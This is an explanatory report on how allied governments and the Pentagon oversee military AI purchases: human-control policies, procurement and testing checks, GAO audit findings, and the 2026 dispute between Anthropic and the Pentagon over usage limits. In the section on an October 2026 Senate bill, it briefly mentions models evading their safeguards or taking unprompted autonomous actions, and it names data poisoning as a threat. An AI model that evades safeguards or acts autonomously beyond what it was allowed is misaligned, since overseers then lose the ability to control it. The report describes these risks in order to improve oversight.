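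CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* identifies a similar gap in Britain, which has no separate purchasing route for software or AI, so buyers rely on assumptions that suit hardware. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but a contract needs to specify the rate, who does the monitoring and what happens when performance falls. The ministry's AI officers have reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. Without consistent terms, two services could buy the same model and obtain different rights over it.

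The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* offers suppliers some help. The law firm Burges Salmon considers it an important indication of how the ministry expects companies to design AI and provide evidence about it. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's own limits can clash with urgent military needs. JSP 936 has no specific procedure for resolving such a clash.

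### NATO and Australia

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under the responsibility principle, members are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. The governability principle calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover all military AI, so they do not specify when a person must decide about an attack.

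NATO's AI principles are political commitments that place no direct duty on companies, and NATO does not approve its members' weapons. A member can meet the principles through an American-style review, a British risk rating or some other process. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could eventually give suppliers specific requirements to meet.

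The Australian Department of Defence published its current policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), in March. The policy treats human judgement and accountability as central to the lawful use of AI. It covers AI from research to disposal and expressly includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Australia's signals intelligence agency follows a separate framework.

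The policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI capability at every stage of its life. When a drone moves from the team buying it to the unit using it, the department must document the transfer of accountability, and the outgoing officer must explain the drone's risks and limits. The officer also chooses a "control model", which describes how people and the system interact. The options include having a person in the loop and machines working together, so the policy does not set a minimum level of direct human control.

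Australia is bound by Article 36, and its policy applies the article's duty to review weapons to AI in weapons. Staff must seek legal advice as early as possible when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon, so that lawyers can decide whether it needs a review and at what stages. Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks describes human control as a system of measures that runs from design through training and the choice of weapon to evaluation after an attack. Legal review is one of these measures and can show which others a weapon needs.

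The March policy does not define what a commander must do when software recommends a target. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that published Australian doctrine does not define this either. The article also proposes a rule for reopening a legal review after a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model inside a decision-support system. The existing policy requires legal advice throughout a weapon's life but has no specific rule for reopening a review after such changes.

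The Australian policy places no explicit duty on suppliers. It requires AI to be reliable and traceable, but the officials responsible for a purchase must decide what records, tests or access to request. Contracts may include strong terms on these points, but the policy does not guarantee them.

### France, the Netherlands and European money

French ministers have repeatedly ruled out lethal weapons that are fully autonomous and outside all human control. In 2021 the armed forces ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules beyond the framework people had set and attack without any assessment by military command. The committee accepted further work on partially autonomous weapons, provided that commanders kept control.

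The drone that searches for tanks inside a fixed area would not be fully autonomous under that definition, because it could not rewrite its instructions. France could therefore keep its promise and still buy a weapon that the United States would classify as autonomous. The committee's conditions for partial autonomy matter more in practice than the ban.

The Netherlands supports meaningful human control. In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies concluded that people can exercise it in the "wider loop", when they choose the weapon, set the target criteria and decide to launch. The government accepted that approach. The Dutch standard is therefore closer to the American one than the wording suggests, since both can accept human decisions made before the weapon finds a particular target.

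The European Union influences companies more directly. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development, and its 2021 regulation bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Applicants must assess the ethics of their projects, and the European Commission screens the proposals. This rule is binding law, but it affects only projects that seek money from the fund, so a member state can still pay for an ineligible weapon itself.

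The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The requirements for companies selling weapons to France or the Netherlands therefore come mainly from national rules and the individual contract.

### Narrow definitions in China and Russia

In a 2018 paper for the UN experts, China listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task
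- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of the conditions or the target
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations

Hardly any real weapon would have all five features on the list. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked anything it met, including their own troops. The Harpy does not meet the description because it attacks radars and does not learn new tasks by itself. Neither does the tank-hunting drone, which searches for a particular kind of target and stops searching when its time runs out.

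China used similar characteristics in 2022 to describe "unacceptable" weapons. Acceptable ones would remain under human control, and people could suspend them at any time. This is a meaningful standard, since a drone that kept attacking after losing its radio link would have trouble meeting it. But China proposed banning only the unacceptable weapons, and the published papers do not explain who in China would check a weapon or what its manufacturer would have to prove.

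A 2019 Russian paper for the same talks contains a different exclusion. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without any operator involvement. "Ordnance" includes munitions, so Russia could arguably exclude loitering munitions like the V2U however they select targets. Requiring no operator involvement could also exclude many other systems, because someone usually sets the mission.

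Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control. It has also suggested that either a human operator or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon. Read literally, this would let one machine supervise another. Russia's public papers give suppliers no clear test of human control.

### Israel's emphasis on human analysis

Israel has said at the UN talks that human judgement will be an integral part of any process involving autonomous weapons, throughout the weapons' life. Like the American standard, this lets people exercise judgement at different stages. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it, but its military lawyers do review weapons.

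In 2024, the Israeli armed forces responded to reports about Lavender, a system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. They described it as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, and said their systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove. By that description, Lavender is a decision-support system, so a policy limited to autonomous weapons would not apply to it. The armed forces did not specify in that response how much checking a person must do before accepting Lavender's output, or what standard a software supplier would have to meet.

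### The policies side by side

| Country or alliance | Wording on the human role | Legal status | Reviewing body | Duty on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Ministry policy, 2022 and 2024 | Depends on risk, up to ministers; lawyers review weapons | Buyers must demand proof of competence and safety; access to models is only recommended |
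| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment, 2021; strategy revised 2024 | Members review their own weapons | None in the principles; certification standard in development |
| Australia | Human judgement and accountability are central | Department policy, March 2026; Article 36 is binding | Accountable Officer and defence lawyers | None explicit |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human control | Government policy; ethics opinion, 2021 | Armed forces ministry; ethics committee advises | EU condition on projects seeking its defence fund |
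| Netherlands | Meaningful human control, including in the "wider loop" | Government policy, based on 2015 advice | Defence ministry | Same EU condition |
| China | Acceptable weapons stay under human control | UN position papers, 2018 and 2022 | None named in the papers | None known |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | UN position papers, from 2019 | None named in the papers | None known |
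| Israel | Human judgement throughout a weapon's life | Statements at the UN | Military lawyers | None known |

The legal status column covers only the wording on human involvement, not the law of war.

### When allies share a system

In an allied operation, each country's forces still answer to their own law and rules of engagement. Even if an American commander is satisfied that a tool allows appropriate human judgement, an Australian who uses its output still has to decide whether Australian rules permit the attack.

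An article in The Cove gives the example of an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. A partner country supplied the model, and its analysts built the intelligence picture over 16 hours. The officer does not know those analysts and cannot fully audit the software, so asks a legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" According to the article, Australian commanders in practice work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool.

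That is a serious weakness, because a screen designed around one country's procedures may not show the information another country's officer needs. It might display a confidence score of 0.94 but not the age of the data or the date of the last model update. The Australian officer could refuse to authorise the strike, but that is difficult with only a minute left and no experience of making that choice.

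The article suggests that units agree on their procedures before deployment. They could label recommendations from a partner's software, require a second person to approve some of them, and have the legal adviser ask whether Australian rules allow the strike, whatever the partner's standard is. These are proposals for units to try, not current doctrine. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by the British think tank RUSI, similarly argues that European forces need to change their procedures and how they delegate authority, as well as buy new technology.

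British rules deal with shared AI more explicitly. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. The rule is weaker when Britain gives its own AI to an ally. The officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy. The ministry acknowledges that partners may use British-developed AI in ways incompatible with its policy.

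In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the Pentagon also uses. A member country cannot simply treat the American or NATO purchase as its own approval, because it may use different data, give officers different powers or connect the software to different weapons. A British team, for example, would have to identify how its setting differs from the original one, and then check that the software still performs acceptably.

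Allies could still save money by reusing much of the first buyer's test evidence. But the supplier may regard it as confidential, and export controls may restrict what the first government can share. JSP 936 tells British teams to check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models would limit how they can maintain and modify a system. A buyer that discovered such a limit after signing the contract might be unable to investigate a fault without another government's permission.

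Updates could also leave allies who started with identical software running different versions. If the Pentagon accepted a new version while Britain spent three weeks retesting it, the two forces might receive different target recommendations from the same sensor data. Installing the update everywhere at once would avoid this, but Britain would have to rely on American tests or use software it had not checked. Allies could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance to share test results, and they could require the supplier to keep the older version running until each country finished its review.

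## How are military AI purchases checked for safety?

Each AI system that the American armed forces buy goes through a series of checks, some compulsory and some advisory, with no single office responsible for approval. The service or agency that wants the system does much of the checking itself. For example, software that searches drone video for armoured vehicles and ranks them for an Army brigade's staff officers would not need the senior review that many autonomous weapons go through, because it only gives advice. It would still have to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its rules on buying and testing software, and get the security approval that military computer systems need before anyone uses them.

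| Check | Is it mandatory? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles | Yes, as department policy, but with no set form of proof | The service or agency |
| Responsible-AI toolkits and worksheets | Mostly advisory | Programme managers, sometimes with the supplier |
| Plans under the software acquisition pathway | Yes, for programmes on that pathway | The programme office; a senior official approves |
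| Test strategy | Yes, but the guidance specific to AI is advisory | The programme office and testers |
| Authorisation to operate | Yes | An official who accepts the security risk |
| Legal review and senior review | Only for weapons; senior review only for some autonomous ones | Military lawyers and senior officials |

### The ethical principles and the guidance built on them

The AI ethical principles of February 2020 followed a 15-month study by an advisory board. There are five, and they apply to all military AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon:

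- responsible: personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI
- equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias
- traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data sources, design and documentation
- reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses
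- governable: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves

The principles set goals but do not specify how a programme can show that it has met them. For the Army's software, traceability should mean that someone can find out which images trained the model, but the principle does not list the records a supplier must keep. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the principles as not enough on their own to put responsible AI into practice.

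The Pentagon has tried to fill this gap with guidance. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary set six priority areas, including governance, the workforce and how the department buys AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit report, a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to different offices.

Other guidance is more practical. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the armed forces adopt commercial technology, published guidelines in November 2021 with worksheets for the planning, development and deployment of AI. Suppliers and the unit's programme managers must answer the worksheets' questions, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023. By 2024 it had also published software and frameworks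 for testing AI, and advice on the risks of generative AI. Outside the Defense Innovation Unit's own projects, most of this material is advisory.

The ethical principles still apply in late 2026, but the Pentagon changed what it means by "Responsible AI" in its January 2026 AI strategy. As GAO summarises it, Responsible AI now involves using models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, and ordered the CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the new approach.

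The addition has little to do with safety in the sense of the 2020 principles. A model with no supplier restrictions could still mistake tractors for tanks. A buyer who treated a lack of restrictions as evidence of responsibility would learn nothing about the model's error rate or whether an officer could switch it off. The order to align existing guidance also makes it hard to know how much of the older advice will remain.

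### Which office runs the checks

The CDAO leads the department's work on responsible AI, but it mainly writes policy and provides tools. The military services and defence agencies carry out the policy and find the staff to do so. The Army, for example, would decide how to apply the principles to its target-ranking software, using whatever help the CDAO could offer.

In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Its head had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The under secretary also oversees developmental testing and takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons. Putting these duties under one official could make them easier to coordinate. The change also moves the responsible-AI staff further from the top of the department, into an organisation whose main business is developing new technology.

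GAO describes three parts of the CDAO that work on responsible AI. The Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy barriers to its use. A policy branch compares proposed uses of AI with existing rules to find gaps, and another branch plans to collect lessons from across the department. The Responsible AI Division's two aims can conflict when a test would delay a system, because the same staff have reasons both to require the test and to drop it.

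### The software acquisition pathway

The Pentagon directs programmes that are mainly software to use its software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures dating from 2020. Older procedures suited tanks and ships, for which engineers fix the requirements years before delivery. The pathway lets a team release a basic version early and improve it in short cycles. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, describe what a programme has to do under it.

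The pathway has a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, the Army's team would have to write several documents before spending heavily on development:

- an acquisition strategy, with sections on data and cybersecurity
- an intellectual property strategy, which covers the Army's rights to use and modify the software, its data and its documentation
- a programme protection plan, to keep sensitive parts such as the model's weights from enemies
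- a test strategy
- a product support strategy, which sets out how the Army will maintain and update the software

A senior official, called the decision authority, then decides whether the programme can enter the execution phase. In that phase, the team repeatedly develops, tests and delivers new versions, with regular feedback from users.

The planning phase is the best time to ask for safety evidence, because the Army still has bargaining power over the supplier. No rule would stop the Army from buying a model under an intellectual property strategy that omits the labelled images used to train it, but without those images the Army may later be unable to retrain the model when enemy crews start covering their vehicles with nets.

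Some of the most widely used military AI does not follow this route closely. Lugo and Davis point out that the Pentagon increasingly buys generative AI through licences for whole platforms. One example is GenAI.mil, which the department has offered to millions of troops, civilian staff and contractors. The pathway's documents suit a programme office that builds and maintains a particular system, but are less suited to buying access to a general-purpose model that the supplier runs.

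The Pentagon has also been slow to write rules specific to buying AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon needs AI acquisition guidance, GAO says* reported GAO's earlier finding that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on the subject. By May 2025, the CDAO had drafted a decision aid that was still under internal review, according to GAO. The pathway may soon change, since the Pentagon is rewriting the policies for all its acquisition pathways and plans to finish by January 2028.

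### Testing and approval for use

Every programme on the pathway needs a test strategy that explains how testers will check that the software does what users need, works with other systems and withstands cyberattack. Conventional software usually produces the same output from the same input, so testers can check it against a list of correct answers. A model that recognises vehicles might find 95% of them in clear weather but only 60% in snow, and no list could cover every combination of weather, terrain and camouflage.

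The CDAO published guidance in 2024 that addresses this problem by advising programmes to define acceptable performance statistically and to map the conditions under which a model works well or badly. The advice is sound, but it is a supplement to the main testing rules, not part of them. A team that did not know about it could write a test strategy that met the compulsory rules and still treated the model like ordinary software.

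The last general check is an authorisation to operate, in which an official reviews the security of a computer system and formally accepts the risk of running it on a military network. Programmes on the software pathway can aim for a continuous authorisation, which lets them release updates without a new decision each time, as long as they keep monitoring and testing the system's security.

An authorisation to operate is mainly a check on cybersecurity. It could stop the Army from fielding software that leaked data to an enemy, but probably not secure software that ranked civilian lorries as missile launchers or gave officers too little information to notice the mistake. If the supplier retrained the model under a continuous authorisation, its rankings could change considerably without any official having to approve the new version's accuracy.

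### What the fiscal 2026 defence act adds

Congress tried to make these checks more uniform in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the CDAO, to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models before the Pentagon buys them, and create a process for approving particular uses.

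The team was due by 1 June 2026 and the framework by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A model that the department began using under the July 2025 agreements might therefore go about two and a half years without a standard assessment. AI companies release new models several times a year, so the supplier would probably have replaced it by then.

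The requirement also covers only "major" systems, which are those with at least 500 users a year within the department, excluding any used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation. An office chatbot with 100,000 users would qualify, but the Army's target-ranking software might not if only 60 staff officers used it, even though its mistakes could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. The act also requires the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. The team could therefore include smaller systems, but assessments are compulsory only for major ones.

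Congress did not set a maximum error rate or any other performance standard. That is reasonable for technology that changes so quickly, but it lets the Pentagon decide what counts as passing. Lawmakers will get some information about those decisions, because the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone.

NSPM-11, the president's memorandum of June 2026, set a much shorter deadline. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were given 120 days, until early October, to change their buying procedures so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. It is unclear how these changes relate to the guidelines due under section 1533. If the faster procedures become routine first, the team may have to adapt its safety assessments to them.

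Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, covering threats such as disloyal employees, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that trains a model. The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing regulations, or take similar action, so that the standards apply to contractors that develop, run, store or host AI for it. The standards could bind suppliers through their contracts, which the ethical principles do not do directly. They would protect a model from sabotage but would not show whether it was accurate enough to rank targets.

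When it writes the standards, the department must weigh the benefits for national security against any slowdown in AI development. A progress update to Congress was due on 16 June 2026. Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon to give speed more weight, and they urge Congress to check that the comparison is rigorous.

Another provision, section 1535, sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for much more capable AI, including safeguards to ensure that humans make decisions where appropriate. The committee must report by 31 January 2027, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own.

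### The October 2026 Senate bill

The checks described so far depend heavily on what suppliers choose to disclose. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 to give the Pentagon more information about the most advanced commercial models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions.

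The bill would generally cover companies whose AI deals with the department are worth $100 million or more. The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to issue reporting rules for them. Companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to the model's weights and training, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions nobody had prompted.

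A company would report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that the information it had given was still accurate and complete.

The reports on model behaviour would probably help human judgement most. Staff officers who rely on a model need to know if it has hidden errors or ignored instructions elsewhere, and the Pentagon would struggle to discover this from its own tests. But the seven-day limit starts only when the company discovers that the problem is "material", so a company that was slow to reach that conclusion could delay its report. The bill would also make the accompanying security guidance voluntary. As Vincent describes it, the bill would not set a level of reliability that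 a model must reach or require the Pentagon to stop using a model after a bad report.

The $100 million threshold would probably include the largest AI companies, but a small company selling specialised targeting software could fall below it. If that software also had fewer than 500 users, it would be exempt from both the new reporting rules and the compulsory assessments under section 1533. Congress could avoid this by adding a test based on use, so that any system that influences an attack would qualify, whatever its price or number of users.

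### What auditors found in ten AI projects

The Government Accountability Office has examined whether defence organisations follow the responsible-AI guidance. It surveyed ten of them: the five military services within the department, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and threats from weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the project descriptions were current to March 2026.

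| Question about the selected AI project | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI priority areas? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |
| Does guidance provide for an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |
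| Does guidance provide for oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

The organisations had done better at setting up committees than at applying the guidance to particular systems. An oversight body can help, but it needs to know a system's risks and watch its performance. If a system's owners do not know whether anyone will monitor it, its performance could decline for months before an officer noticed.

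The sample was small, and the auditors caution that it does not represent the whole department. The CDAO knew of 378 uses of AI in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the survey covered less than 3% of them. The organisations reported on themselves, and an early-stage project might have good reasons for not identifying its risks. The survey measured whether offices had procedures, so it cannot show how often the systems made mistakes. It also took place before the January 2026 strategy, and the pressure to move quickly has since increased.

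The auditors' findings about the central offices are better supported, because they rest on staffing figures and internal records. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, which has coordinated this work since 2021, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, during the gap, officials from four of the organisations had problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty finding out about other organisations' practices while it built its own oversight structure. CDAO officials blamed competing priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. The council resumed its meetings but still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet.

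*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office was restructuring after its move. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort from the 2022 plan were still incomplete. Meanwhile, the department's fiscal 2026 budget included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems.

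Some problems could leave a programme without the means to follow the guidance, even if it tried. A Marine Corps respondent said the responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on targeting takes place. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

The auditors recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with its staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both in an email but gave no completion date, and both recommendations were still open in October 2026. The auditors also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out their earlier recommendations on AI. One was to set a timetable for defining which employees make up the AI workforce. The Pentagon had accepted it only in part, and GAO still listed it as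 open in September 2025.

### What buyers struggle to obtain

The audit office's April 2026 study of 13 AI purchases helps explain why programmes find these checks difficult. The auditors chose the four Pentagon purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to include different technologies, contract types and stages of development. Across all 13 purchases, they analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible.

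Officials at all the agencies interviewed had trouble getting access to technical experts. A contracting officer without a data scientist may not know which test to ask for, or whether a supplier's accuracy figure means anything. The agencies also struggled with data rights. Staff on the mapping agency's Maven programme, which detects objects in images and video, held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme managers to work out what rights they needed. Even then, they wanted more training on writing the contract clauses.

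A supplier can also add AI that the buyer didn't ask for, so the contract has no safety requirements for it. One civilian agency bought software to track equipment maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot. GAO warns that buying AI features without specific contract terms increases the risk of problems such as "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Military buyers could face the same risk when a supplier adds an AI feature to a program they already use.

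The Army's Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure for AI, had a separate contract for test and evaluation services, which is one way to avoid relying entirely on the developer's figures. But none of the four agencies that made the purchases systematically recorded what it had learned, so other teams might not hear about a useful arrangement or a mistake. The auditors recommended that each agency require its staff to collect these lessons, and all four agreed.

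The sample of 13 purchases was too small to represent the whole government, and nine of them were civilian. The auditors reported the difficulties that most agencies mentioned, which would tend to leave out problems specific to the armed forces, such as testing a model against an enemy trying to fool it.

### Testers who arrive too late

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compares the Pentagon's testing policies with the methods of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as a design changes, collect feedback from users throughout, and use "digital twins" (virtual copies of a product). The auditors also examined documents from selected weapons programmes and visited three military test organisations.

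The policies for software and for urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for most other weapons, which account for most spending on weapons purchases, largely did not. The documents of the programmes the auditors examined did not reflect the practices either.

The report was mainly about delivering weapons faster, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety. But early testing is especially important for AI. Testers who join the project after the Army signs the contract may find that the supplier does not have to provide the training data or an older version of the model for comparison. User feedback is also important, because a staff officer may misread a confidence score that an engineer would easily understand.

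The auditors made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which was that the Navy should require a process for getting regular user feedback. The Navy plans instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives onto their test planning teams. As of March 2026, the department expected to revise its main testing policies by the end of the year, while the Army and Navy expected to take until the end of 2027.

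### Why a scenario study rated human oversight "Partial"

The audits show that some programmes do not follow the guidance well. In a June 2026 study, Lugo and Davis examined whether a conscientious programme office could work out what to do from the rules. They imagined an Army-style team buying software that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a person making the final decision. They then took the team through the planning phase of the software pathway, using 20 policy documents as the team's instructions.

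For comparison, they repeated the exercise with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. This helped them to separate weaknesses that affect all software from those specific to AI. They examined five subjects and gave each one of three ratings:

- "Explicit" if the rules gave a direct instruction, such as a required document, a responsible person or an event that triggers a decision
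- "Partial" if the rules were relevant but too general for teams to apply consistently
- "Absent" if there was no meaningful guidance

Testing received an "Explicit" rating because the CDAO's specialist guidance supplied what the main testing rules lacked. Data rights, cybersecurity and traceability, long-term maintenance, and human oversight were all rated "Partial".

The Pentagon's ethical principles, the 2021 memorandum and the 2022 plan all set expectations for human oversight: clear accountability, limits on use, and ways for people to supervise a system or switch it off. These were enough to avoid an "Absent" rating for human oversight. But the main instruction for the software pathway does not require a document on human oversight, and no review has to confirm that oversight is technically possible before development begins. Lugo and Davis therefore classified the gap as a missing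 decision point.

The decision authority could approve the Army's target-ranking software after receiving every compulsory document, yet never see how an officer would reject a recommendation. A good programme manager might include that information anyway, but another might assume that showing the officer an "approve" button was enough.

A planner using flight-planning software can check a route against the aircraft's fuel, weight and weather data, and can get the same answer by running the program again. An officer supervising a targeting model has to judge a probabilistic recommendation, often without being able to reconstruct it, and has to recognise when the model is working outside the conditions it was tested for. Ordinary software reviews do not assess whether officers can do this.

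One of the study's two authors, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings, so it is unknown whether another expert would have agreed. The study covered written rules for an imaginary programme, and a real office might do better or worse than the rules require. The 20 documents included the Pentagon's instruction on human factors in design, which could cover part of the gap, but the explanation of the rating hardly discusses it. The main observation is easier to verify than the rating because anyone can check whether the pathway requires a plan for human oversight.

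The rating for long-term maintenance may be too high. It relied partly on White House budget office guidance that recommends contract terms on monitoring, independent testing and returning to an earlier version of a model. That guidance does not apply to AI bought as part of a national security system, a category that would normally include targeting software. Even with the guidance, the researchers found no standard rule on how far performance must fall before a team has to retrain a model or seek new approval. They warn that teams may therefore treat a major change to a model as a routine software update.

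Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI. It would require programmes to document their training data, define what triggers retraining or a new review, and show how people will oversee the system. This would turn existing advice into required documents that a decision authority could reject if they were inadequate. It would also add paperwork to a process that Pentagon leaders want to shorten.

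### The case for speed and the critics' answer

Defence officials argue that the armed forces need AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Delay also reduces safety, since troops who wait two years for a better system have to keep using a worse one. Staff on Project Linchpin told the auditors that the traditional approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. In the January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not behave quite as people intend.

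Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying very powerful technology without sensible safeguards, which could have catastrophic consequences. The strategy allowed 90 days to establish benchmarks for AI models, which another critic, Dalton, quoted in R Street's *Tech leader*, considered far too short for such a difficult problem. Dalton also objected that the CDAO could order an intelligence agency to release its data even if the agency refused. If someone then misused an AI model trained on that data, it would be unclear who was responsible.

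The Pentagon's argument is strongest against checks that repeat work or take months. Fully retesting a model after every small update, for example, could leave troops with an outdated version during a war. But several of the auditors' proposals would take little time. Giving the council a charter and making the responsible-AI tools available on classified networks would not delay any system. Bringing in testers earlier could even speed up delivery, because faults are easier to correct before a contract is signed than after a system is in use.

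Hegseth's comparison of risks also requires evidence about each system. Moving quickly may well be right for a program that drafts supply reports but wrong for one that ranks targets. An office can judge this only if it knows what could go wrong, and four of the ten organisations in the auditors' survey had not identified the operational risks of the project they described.

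## Can a supplier forbid a military use of its AI?

A supplier can refuse to sell its AI unless the buyer accepts limits on military use, but it cannot force a government to accept them. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over what the government may do to a company that refuses to sell without such limits. By December a federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic, and an appeals court in Washington had ruled for the Pentagon under a different law. Neither court recognised a right for suppliers to impose limits on military use.

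### Anthropic's contract and its two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Much of what followed is undisputed and appears in Judge Rita Lin's final ruling of 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. A Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the CDAO signed the two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring Anthropic's AI into work across the department.

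Anthropic's usage policy applied throughout. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not block a use, and because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, it might never have learned of a breach.

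In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic justified the exception for surveillance by arguing that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold several sets of records about Americans, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person far faster than analysts could. An all-lawful-uses clause would permit this if no law forbade it.

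The other exception concerned weapons that Claude would operate by itself. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes the possibility that Claude could identify a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike. As the courts describe them, neither exception stopped Claude from proposing targets to a person, so Anthropic's limits would have allowed the decision-support work that armed forces already do with such models.

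### The memo of 9 January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand on Anthropic into general policy in the AI strategy memo of 9 January, which also redefined "Responsible AI". In a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The instruction covers a chatbot that drafts supply reports as well as weapons software.

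Such a clause replaces the supplier's list of prohibited uses with the limits set by law. American law does not ban autonomous weapons as a class, and the directive lets the Pentagon approve them, so the clause would allow the Pentagon to build Claude into one.

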